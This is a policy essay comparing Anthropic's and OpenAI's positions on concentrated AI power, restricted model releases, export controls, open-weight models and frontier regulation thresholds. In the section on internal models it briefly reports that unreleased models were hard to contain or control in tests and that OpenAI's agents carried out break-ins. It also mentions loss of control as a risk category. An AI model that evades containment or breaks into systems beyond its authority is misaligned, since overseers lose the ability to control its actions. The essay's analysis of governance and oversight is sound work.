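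Someone who wanted a single laboratory in charge probably wouldn't write this. Amodei had made a similar point two months earlier on *60 Minutes*, saying he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, a remark Fortune reported. Asked who had elected him and Altman, he said no one had. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called it "dangerous to view companies as unilaterally shaping the world".

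That essay also contains Amodei's closest proposal to the view Altman rejects. Amodei supported an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure a lead in powerful AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then offer more and more countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. A small group would hold the technology and hand out the benefits, much as in Altman's description. But the group would consist of elected governments, and Amodei was thinking of competition with China and did not want to take AI away from Americans. That distinction might reassure people in countries outside the coalition less than it reassures him.

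Amodei's domestic proposals would also give the power to a government. In June he urged that officials be able to block unsafe releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under that rule, Anthropic could not release a dangerous model just because it trusted itself. One weakness is that governments are slow. Amodei acknowledges this in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree-like creature in The Lord of the Rings who takes a whole day to say hello. If officials cannot keep up, they may depend on the companies to tell them what is dangerous, which would leave much of the real power with the companies.

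Anthropic also tries to make its products resist concentrations of power. Claude's constitution lists a takeover by a group of people using AI among the worst outcomes, and it includes Anthropic and its employees among those who might attempt one. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on a crowd. *AI-Enabled Coups* makes a similar argument.

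However, it offers limited protection against Anthropic itself. The company wrote the constitution and can rewrite it. The constitution covers the Claude models on general sale, but Anthropic also trains some specialized models that do not fully fit it. A chief executive planning something illegitimate would be unlikely to choose a model trained to refuse.

Anthropic's business strategy gives its critics a better argument than anything Amodei has said about monopoly. The company describes its existence as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave that position to others. This reasoning assumes that Anthropic will have rivals, but it also gives the company a reason to stay ahead of them. A company that trusts itself more than its competitors may come to see its own growing lead as good for the world, and the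 reasoning sets no limit on how large that lead should be.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" and to stop competing with and start helping any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. If every company made and kept the second promise, only one project would remain. The aim was to avoid a careless race in the final stages of AGI development, the danger that Armstrong and his colleagues modeled. Altman has publicly doubted Anthropic's safety, which suggests that he would not apply the promise to Anthropic.

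### Who got Mythos

OpenAI restricted the release of a model years before Anthropic existed. In February 2019 it published only a small version of GPT-2, saying it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei was at OpenAI throughout. Many researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger to attract attention, and Altman said much the same about Mythos seven years later.

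Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it did not plan to make this version generally available. Instead, through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to large technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, and several dozen other organizations that maintain important software. These organizations were to use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said it eventually wanted to make models of this class widely available, once it had better safeguards, and by June it was offering the public Fable 5 with added safeguards.

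Altman compared Anthropic's approach to telling people that you have built a bomb and then selling them a shelter. Anthropic did gain publicity and grateful corporate customers, but a warning can be good marketing and still describe a real danger. If the flaws were real, somebody had to repair them, and releasing the model to everyone on the same day would have favored attackers. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a hospital may take months to install a repair.

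The choice of recipients deserves more criticism. Apple and Microsoft already employ some of the world's best security engineers, while a volunteer maintaining a small but widely used program has nobody to help. Project Glasswing reached some of these volunteers through the Linux Foundation and donations to open-source projects. Still, Anthropic decided which organizations counted as important, and those it left out had no right of appeal. A competing bank could fairly ask why JPMorgan got to use the model first. This is a modest version of the dependence on one laboratory's judgment that Altman objects to.

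OpenAI introduced its own program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It let people who verified their identity use OpenAI's models for security work that the company would otherwise have restricted. A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer requests about defensive security, and said it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

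Anthropic gave access to a limited set of organizations it had picked, while OpenAI set conditions under which many more people could apply. Independent researchers had a better chance with OpenAI, and published conditions are harder to bend in favor of friends. OpenAI's wider program was also easier to abuse, because checking someone's identity does not establish what they will do later. The companies were also offering different models. If Mythos was the more dangerous one, as Anthropic's description implied, OpenAI may have been more open partly because it had less to worry about.

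OpenAI's scheme was still a restricted release, because it gave people OpenAI selected a more capable tool than the public got. Altman's account of "people having the agency" doesn't mention that OpenAI chose those people. He could defend the restriction as temporary, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Both defenses depend on how soon the restrictions end and, if they remain, whether outsiders can see why.

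### When the government decides

In June 2026, US export controls took both Mythos and Fable 5 offline. Export controls restrict which technologies may go to foreigners, and governments usually apply them to physical goods such as chips and machine tools. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected organizations, and those using it to find flaws lost access. It had judged Fable 5 safe enough for the public. Altman had criticized Anthropic's decisions about access as too restrictive, but the government's were more restrictive. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models.

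OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A request is less coercive than a control, and OpenAI could in theory have refused, but a company that wants government contracts and friendly rules has strong reasons to agree. An informal request may lack published criteria or a way for customers to challenge it. Both companies' users found that officials could decide which models they were allowed to use. The episode also weakens the contrast Altman drew in October, because OpenAI had by then accepted the kind of delay he did not want Congress to write into law.

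There are good reasons for a government to have this power, since voters can remove it from office and judges can overrule it, whereas nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can do much about their chief executives. The coup research points to the opposite danger, because a head of state with exclusive control of the strongest AI already commands the army and the police, which a company would first have to win over. gentic.news' *Anthropic CEO Warns of Dual Threat* quotes Amodei as saying, "We don't want to make companies more powerful than the government." He added that he also did not want a government "so powerful that it can't be stopped", and that both problems had arrived at once.

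Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon turned this into a practical question. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI agreed to its own contract with the Pentagon within hours. Altman said that the contract contained the same two limits and that he opposed the label, but he also argued that governments should be more powerful than private companies and that it was bad for society if companies abandoned the democratic process because they disliked whoever was in power. Amodei answered that the military,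 not Anthropic, makes military decisions, but that in a few cases AI could undermine the democracy it was supposed to defend. Altman is right that a company should not be able to veto the policy of an elected government. But Anthropic was refusing to supply a service, and the Pentagon could buy from another company, as it did from OpenAI. Anthropic's position is defensible because it has competitors; if it had been the only laboratory with such a model, its refusal would have been a veto. The government's best argument was that it could not let a supplier decide on grounds of conscience what would work in a war, but it could have met that need by changing suppliers, without punishing Anthropic.

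### Models that stay inside the companies

The public cannot debate access to models it does not know exist. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than those they sold, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

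Keeping a model internal is stricter than anything Anthropic did with Mythos, which Apple and the Linux Foundation could access. It prevents customers from misusing the model, but OpenAI's agents carried out their break-ins while working for OpenAI. Anthropic responded to the report by saying that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Its response is also a good answer to the single-laboratory view.

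Internal use also brings the concentration of power that Altman warns about. Charlotte Stix and her colleagues at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, studied this in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). The paper describes how a company could use its best model for AI research, build a better model from the results, and repeat the process while the public saw only older products. Nobody outside the company would know how large the gap had become. Even without intending any harm, the company could find after a year that it had capabilities neither its competitors nor its government could match.

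OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. If nothing else changed, slower releases would widen the gap between what its staff can use and what the public can use. To prevent that, a company has to slow its training as well, or let more outsiders see what it has. Critics of voluntary slowdowns include the political communication scholar Dave Karpf.

In September, when Altman backed Amodei's call for slower progress, he said OpenAI would give outside testers the same access as its staff, Stanciuc reported. A tester who can examine an unreleased model can warn the government about it even if no customer ever uses it. Such testers would do more to prevent a secret concentration of power than another million ChatGPT subscriptions would, provided that they can publish their findings and OpenAI cannot end their access because it dislikes the results.

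## Which models the rules should cover

Altman would exempt models a generation or two behind the best. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic told Politico that its own rules also cover only frontier models. The two companies can agree on that wording and still want different laws, because "frontier" can mean either the models that currently lead the field or any model able to do something dangerous, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. A model that can do that this year will still be able to do it in ten years, even after better models have overtaken it.

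This hardly mattered while older models were too weak to do much damage, but OpenAI has now rated Astra "critical" for cyber capability. Within a year or two Astra will be an old model, and it will still be as capable of breaking into computers as it was when OpenAI released it.

### Four ways to draw the line

Laws usually measure models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Developers can estimate the figure before they start, and regulators can check it against the chips the developer used. But a developer with better methods can reach the same ability with less compute. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) points out that more efficient designs could undermine legal thresholds based on compute. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, adds to the problem because it needs far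 less compute than training from scratch.

Lawmakers can also base coverage on the developer's size, measured by revenue or research spending. This spares students and startups and covers companies that can afford to comply, but a developer's size is not a measure of its model. Revenue is a particularly poor guide to companies that give their models away, because a lab can publish a very capable model and earn almost nothing from it.

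Measured capability comes closest to what people are worried about. Testers check whether a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software, and the rules apply if it can. But no one knows whether the rules apply to a model until someone tests it. If a law relied on capability alone, regulators would have to test every model or trust developers to say which ones were dangerous. In practice, they need a simple first filter, such as compute, to decide which models to examine. A model can also gain abilities after its release, as users find better ways to prompt it and connect it to new tools.

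Altman's phrase "a generation or two behind" implies a threshold based on how far a model trails the leading one. Such a threshold keeps the number of regulated companies small and never needs updating. However, "generation" has no agreed meaning. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but only about three to go from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, so two generations could last half a year or nearly five years. The rules would also stop covering competitors' models when the leading company released a better one, even though the competitors' models hadn't changed.

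### The figures in SB 53 and in the companies' proposals

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses both training compute and developer revenue to determine which rules apply. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the law's definitions. A frontier model is a foundation model (a broadly trained model adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Those with annual gross revenues above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties. Legislators originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

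Anthropic (2026) published its own figures in June in its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would apply only to developers that met both a compute test and a financial test. OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law the same month and gave no figures.

| | Training compute | Size of developer | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Extra duties above $500 million in annual gross revenue | No test |
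| Anthropic, June 2026 | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Possible later threshold |
| OpenAI, June and September 2026 | No figure | "Well-resourced" laboratories, no figure | "Most capable" models, no figure |

Anthropic's compute threshold is a tenth of California's. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold would cover models on the scale of one that is now more than three years old. It is a stretch to call all of those frontier models. The financial test narrows the proposal to the biggest companies, but that includes some whose models are well behind the leader's, and Altman would exempt those models.

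Old models would add only a modest burden, however, because companies would not have to test them again each year. A company would have to publish a new system card, a report on a model's tests and abilities, when it released a model for general use that was materially more capable than its own earlier ones in one of four areas of risk, or that had weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. It would also have to report on its overall risks at least every six months, covering every model it offers to customers, so older models would stay under observation.

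The two financial tests could treat companies that publish their models differently. SB 53 counts gross revenue from any business, so a laboratory that gave its models away and relied on investors' money might never reach $500 million, and would not have the extra duties in California. Anthropic's proposal would cover the same laboratory if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes two layers of rules. The lower layer copies the requirements that California, New York and Illinois have in common. The upper layer, which applies only to the "most capable frontier models", is a pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Altman's remark about older models fits the upper layer reasonably well but the lower one poorly, because a model above California's 10²⁶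 threshold stays above it however old it gets. If Congress adopted California's definitions along with its requirements, OpenAI would be supporting rules that still cover models several generations behind.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, annotated OpenAI's blueprint and criticized its missing figures. It found that the blueprint set out pre-emption, the overriding of state laws, in much more detail than thresholds or methods of measurement, though everything else depended on those thresholds and methods. OpenAI had described its recommendations as guiding principles and expected others to refine the details, which is reasonable for a number that may be out of date in a year. But without the figures, nobody can check Altman's claim to favor lighter rules by counting the models that each proposal covers.

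By September OpenAI had moved a little closer to a definition. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules that are "capability-based" (Lehane, 2026). He wanted them to apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and to exempt anyone working nowhere near the frontier. That exemption can conflict with a capability-based rule, because a company nowhere near the frontier in 2028 may well have a model that can do everything Astra can.

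### One capability, a year later

Suppose the leading company trains model A with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and testers find that it can guide an unskilled person through a serious attack on an electricity network. A year later the company has released two newer generations, but model A can still do this.

Meanwhile, training methods have become three times as efficient. A large competitor uses them to build model B, which is as capable as A but took only about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. A startup that earns $100 million a year and spends $400 million on research uses the same methods and as much computation to build model C, which is equally capable. Whether the rules cover each of these three equally dangerous models depends on the criteria lawmakers chose.

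| Type of line | Model A, a year old | Model B, from a large competitor | Model C, from a startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than two generations behind the leader | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Fixed capability | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| SB 53's compute figure | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Anthropic's compute and financial figures | Covered | Covered | Exempt |

The fixed capability line covers all three, while the relative line exempts them. Anthropic's figures cover the large competitor but not the startup, so its present proposal only approximates a capability rule, and the approximation will get worse over time. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, a compute threshold ten times lower than California's covers equally capable models for about two years longer (log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1). By the third year, a developer could match model A with about 7 × 10²⁴ operations and fall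 below Anthropic's line as well.

Altman's resilience argument is a reason to exempt model A after a year, since electricity companies will have had time to fix the weaknesses it exploits. Regulating one more equivalent model also achieves little if several are already in circulation. OpenAI used similar reasoning in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, where it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. A fixed line would also cover more developers every year as training became cheaper, eventually including university departments.

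But some defenses take a week and others take years, so the number of generations that have passed does not show whether the electricity companies have fixed anything. A relative exemption also helps models spread faster, and their spread then seems to justify exempting the next one. A better rule would keep the capability line and raise it for a particular danger when there is evidence that defenses have caught up.

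Regular reviews could do this. SB 53 directs the California Department of Technology to advise legislators every year on updating the definitions, and Anthropic wants a federal agency to review its criteria at least as often. But if reviewers only raise the threshold to keep pace with the newest models, they will turn a fixed threshold into a relative one without anyone having voted for that change.

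### Where OpenAI's exemption came from

OpenAI has wanted to spare less capable models from burdensome regulation since at least 22 May 2023, when Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. They proposed an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect and restrict any project above a certain level of capability or computing resources. They wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without requirements such as licenses and audits.

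They proposed this exemption because the risks of existing systems seemed similar to those of other internet technologies, and because they thought strict standards for existing systems would take attention away from superintelligence, by which they meant systems far more capable than AGI. GPT-4 was two months old at the time, so the exemption covered the most capable models in the world, including OpenAI's own.

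OpenAI has since accepted rules for its best models, including independent audits, so it now supports more regulation than it did in 2023. At that time, it would have exempted a model because it was not dangerous enough to need strict rules. In Altman's recent version, a model is exempt because it is no longer among the best. Astra might qualify for that reason in 2028, but it would be hard to exempt for the 2023 reason, which would mean arguing that a model with a "critical" cyber rating poses the same sort of risk as an ordinary website.

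Lehane's word "capability-based" and OpenAI's practice are both closer to the 2023 statement than to Altman's remark. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, under its Preparedness Framework the company rates models by what they can do and sets safeguards to match, regardless of legal compute thresholds. If OpenAI wrote that approach into its legislative proposals, most of its difference with Anthropic over which models to cover would disappear.

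### How far open-weight models trail

A model's age matters most when its developer has published its weights, the trained parameters that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. The developer can't recall downloaded copies, though it can patch or withdraw an old model that it runs only as a service.

To find out how soon a frontier capability reaches this stage, researchers measure the time between the first date on which a closed model achieved a given test score and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used this method to put GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 3.4 months behind in June. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, matching GPT-5.4. But Anthropic's Fable 5 had already scored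 60, and the method cannot show how long an open model will take to reach that score.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compares models using its own index, which combines the results of many tests. In *The Epoch Brief* (1 June 2026), Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards reported that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by about four months since January. The average gap in scores was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier measured a slightly smaller gap of three months and about 7 points.

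The newer result's two measures of the gap, four months and 8 points, don't fit together neatly. Epoch AI has also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, 8 points would take about seven months. Either the frontier moved unusually fast in early 2026, or it moved in jumps, and open models caught up with one jump just before the next. The four-month figure may therefore understate how far behind the open models are.

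The lag is longer in hacking, the capability most relevant to Altman's examples. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from 16 October by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Chinese models, both open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI.

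All these figures compare publicly available models. OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger ones internally, so the time from when a capability first exists to when anyone can download it is longer than the published lag. The published lag is still the useful figure for a bank or a software company, because most defenders cannot prepare with a model they cannot access. Public tests can also overstate the ability of a model whose developer trained it with those tests in mind, which would make the true lag even longer.

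An open-weight equivalent of model A would probably appear about six months after A's release. This supports part of Altman's case. By the time A is a year old, anyone will have been able to download a model with the same abilities for months, so strict rules for A alone would do little good. The important moment for a regulator is therefore month six, when a developer is about to publish the open version.

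Whether Altman's line would require a test at that moment depends on how long a generation lasts. If it lasts a year, the open version is only half a generation behind and arguably still belongs to the frontier. If it lasts three months, the open version is two generations behind, and its developer can publish it untested. Lehane wrote that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response rather than at the frontier, which suggests that OpenAI would exempt them from the rules. In the same essay, he predicted that open models would increasingly approach "today's frontier" and become widely available.

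### The open-weights letter

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered responding, possibly with sanctions on Chinese labs it accused of stealing American research through distillation. Much of the American technology industry then signed an open letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models.

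Axios credited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with leading the effort, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, wrote that Microsoft had guided the letter. The letter is dated 24 July. More than 50 companies backed it at first, and Willison counted 235 by 2 August. OpenAI and Google were not on the original list. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, wrote that they signed within days, after their absence had become the focus of news coverage. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

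*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and spread the gains from AI more widely. It acknowledges that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, and that others can alter the model in ways that are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that if everyone relied on a few closed models, the failure of one could affect everyone. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". It does not say that very capable open models should be exempt from testing, so OpenAI could sign it without contradicting its own proposal to evaluate the most capable models before release.

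Amodei answered on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States. Whether weights were open did not affect that risk, he argued, because the most dangerous model might be one that a government trained in secret for its army. He was less worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems. He thought open weights might well increase these risks, but he saw no point in forbidding American businesses to use open-weight models, because attackers were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

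He proposed mandatory safety tests for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", and a full exemption for less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that tests should settle such questions, rather than assumptions.

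Amodei has the better argument on this point. The signatories relied on the history of open-source software, where many people reading the same code find and repair its flaws. Model weights are billions of numbers that no one can read in that way. Outside researchers do learn a lot from open models, including about their safety, but a repaired version does not replace the copies that people have already downloaded, so an attacker can keep using the old one.

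### The case against Anthropic's position

Critics suspected Anthropic of a commercial motive. The company sells access to closed models and has never published one with open weights, so cheap open competitors threaten its income. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that how a company makes money can help predict its position. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anybody who wants to run a model. The observation works less well for OpenAI. Like Anthropic, it sells closed models and was preparing to sell shares to the public, yet it signed. OpenAI had published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in 2025, though it keeps its best models closed. Its late signature could reflect conviction or embarrassment, but is weak evidence of either.

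Masnick focused on distillation, which Amodei wants the government to deter when companies do it on an industrial scale. He sees it as learning from other people's work, much as frontier models do in training, and he thought the complaint was hypocritical from a company that had paid a large settlement over pirated books. He also warned that restricting open models would push developers towards foreign tools. In his headline, he accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good, which overstates the disagreement. The signatories had also called for targeted legal measures against unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models, and Amodei quoted that approach with approval. Masnick's argument about distillation is also irrelevant to whether a dangerous model should be tested.

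The Next Web noted that Anthropic's own words set an awkward precedent. When export controls took Mythos and Fable 5 offline in June, Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said the capability in question was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The signatories made a similar argument in July, saying that restricting one kind of model takes a capability away only from people who obey the rules. Anthropic can reply that it wants the same test for everyone, whereas the export order singled out two of its products.

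That reply works only if the test applies to everyone. Amodei conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thought China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, because it would be a victim too. Until China agrees, an American testing law would bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta while Chinese companies kept publishing their weights. The government could ban American businesses from using those models, but Amodei had already explained why that would not stop an attacker. So his proposal is weakest against the Chinese open-weight models that started the argument.

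### One test for open and closed models

If every capable model were tested in the same way, it would be much harder for an open model to pass than for a closed one with the same abilities. OpenAI wants evaluators to consider a model's safeguards as well as its raw abilities, and Anthropic wants them to judge the risk that remains with "active safeguards" in place. The developer of a closed model can use filters to block dangerous requests and have staff watch for suspicious accounts. The developer of an open model can add filters too, but users can remove them, so a sensible evaluator would have to assume that an attacker will.

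Anthropic proposes letting a regulator block a model's release after a bad result, and OpenAI does not. For an open-weight model, such a block could have the same effect as a ban. Amodei accurately denied wanting to ban open-weight models, but the critics were right that his rules could keep the most capable ones off the market. He pointed to research on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio, which might make open models safer.

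OpenAI once reasoned similarly about its own products. In a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, OpenAI said it had offered an early model as an online service because it could not adjust access to an openly released model that turned out to be harmful. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that a developer should not open-source a model, at least at first, if its risks are extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of openness.

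OpenAI now puts more weight on defense. Lehane cited Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a period in which the best models can help secure important systems before attackers have anything as good. In cybersecurity, this window appears from the measurements to last about six months after a closed model's release, long enough to fix a web browser and get the new version to most of its users. Amodei's example was a virus that could cause a pandemic, which he feared a model could help someone make from widely available materials. He expected the defense to take years even in the best case, as the American program to produce Covid-19 vaccines had shown.

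## Licensing, testing and regulatory capture

The two companies' written proposals differ most over what should happen after a model fails a safety test. Anthropic wants the government to be able to keep that model off the market, while OpenAI wants the developer to publish the findings, explain its response and then decide for itself whether to release the model.

Licensing requires a developer to get official permission before training or releasing a model. Most of the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed don't require permission, but critics of both companies tend to call every such proposal "licensing".

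### What a developer would have to do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) best shows what these rules would mean in practice, because it turns general ideas into duties with deadlines. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July with four other members. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

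The lightest duty is to publish a safety plan. A large developer would have to describe how it recognizes dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and protects the model's weights. It would have to follow the plan but would not have to wait for anyone to approve it. It would also have to publish risk assessments with each new model and tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours about a serious incident, such as a theft of weights or a loss of control. Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million a day for each violation.

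Once a year, an independent auditor would check whether the company had done what it promised. Neither the auditor nor the company could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Such an audit can reveal broken promises, but a company that promises very little can pass it easily.

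Outside testers examine the model itself by trying to get it to do something dangerous, such as guiding them through an attack on a network, to see whether its safeguards prevent it. They may work for a government agency or a private organization, and they usually have access to the model for a few weeks when it is nearly finished.

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety tester who works inside the company with access like its staff's. The evaluator can watch employees make decisions long before there is a finished model to test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and bank regulators place examiners in the largest banks. Working this closely with a company can also make inspectors less independent. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its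 supervision, and he found examiners too ready to defer to the banks.

The House bill's nearest equivalent is an "independent verification organization", which the largest developers would have to hire and the Commerce Department would license. The verifier would judge whether a company's plan is good enough, including for models used only internally, whereas the auditor checks whether the company followed its plan. It would report to the department and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so that the company could not soften the findings first. The verifier would have a strong reason to raise problems early, because it could lose its license if safeguards it had vouched for proved inadequate, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

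The verifier could see unredacted records and talk to staff only "upon request", which is less access than an employee has. Someone who sits among the researchers may overhear a worry that an outsider wouldn't know to ask about. The company would also choose and pay its own verifier, much as banks chose and paid the agencies that gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities before 2008.

A power to block or reverse a release goes further than any of this, because it lets the government overrule the developer. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials would have to identify a present or imminent danger, and could not hold a model back just because its developer had failed to show that it was safe.

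### Which of these amount to licensing

A licensing requirement is easiest to recognize when the government never answers, because the developer has to wait. If officials only have the power to block, the developer can go ahead until they use it.

Amodei compares AI with "cars, airplanes, or drugs", but of these the United States requires advance government approval only for new airplane designs and new drugs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an aircraft design before an airline can carry passengers in it, and the Food and Drug Administration has to approve a drug before anyone can sell it. Carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards, and the government checks some cars later and can order recalls.

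Amodei's own proposal is somewhere between the two. Developers would have to test their models, and the government could block or reverse a release if the results were bad. But *Policy on the AI Exponential* does not specify whether a company could release a tested model while officials were still deciding. The proposal is a license if the company had to wait for their decision, and a veto if it did not. The comparison with the FAA suggests a license.

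The FRONTIER Act's one license-like provision is a registration requirement, much like registering a business. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and filing it involves no judgment about safety.

Amodei's latest proposal comes closer to licensing. In November he proposed that the government's power to block should also cover training and internal use. Before training starts, officials have no model to test, so they would have to judge the company's risk assessment, security and record. No sensible company would commit an enormous number of chips to a training run that the government might stop partway through, so companies would ask for approval first, and the veto would work like a license even if the law didn't call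 it one.

### How Anthropic came to ask for a veto

Before taking this position, Anthropic supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety practices, hoping that the evidence would help legislators write better rules later. Amodei explained in June 2026 that in 2023 and 2024 the company could see serious dangers coming but not the form they would take, so any detailed law risked missing the point. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary rules. He warned that requirements that matter very little can easily take up 95% of the effort of following a fixed list, while some of the biggest risks are missing from it.

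Mythos convinced Amodei that disclosure was no longer enough. He argued that the model's ability to find security flaws proved that the risks had arrived. He proposed a regulator that would have large models tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only on those grounds, and the law would need protections against political favoritism. An agency like the FAA could do the testing, or private organizations could compete to do it under government inspection, an arrangement known as "regulatory markets". Amodei added that models might one day resemble nuclear material more than airplanes, and would then need stricter rules.

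On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Two concern the speed of AI development, and the other three deal with risk assessments, testing and evaluators. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that companies would assess the risks every time they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, licensed outsiders or both would test the models. Every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access".

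Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September and has since begun working with some. The White House agreement that month recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. Amodei still wants a law, because even if most companies behave well, one that doesn't could endanger everybody. That is a good argument for making safeguards mandatory, and it applies to Anthropic too, since a company can drop a safeguard it adopted voluntarily.

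In Part 2, Amodei also made it a condition that decisions to block a model follow a defined process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had reason to care about this, because export controls had taken two of its models offline in June. The government can evidently already stop a release when it wants to, so the choice is partly about whether that power should have published rules.

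### How far OpenAI would go

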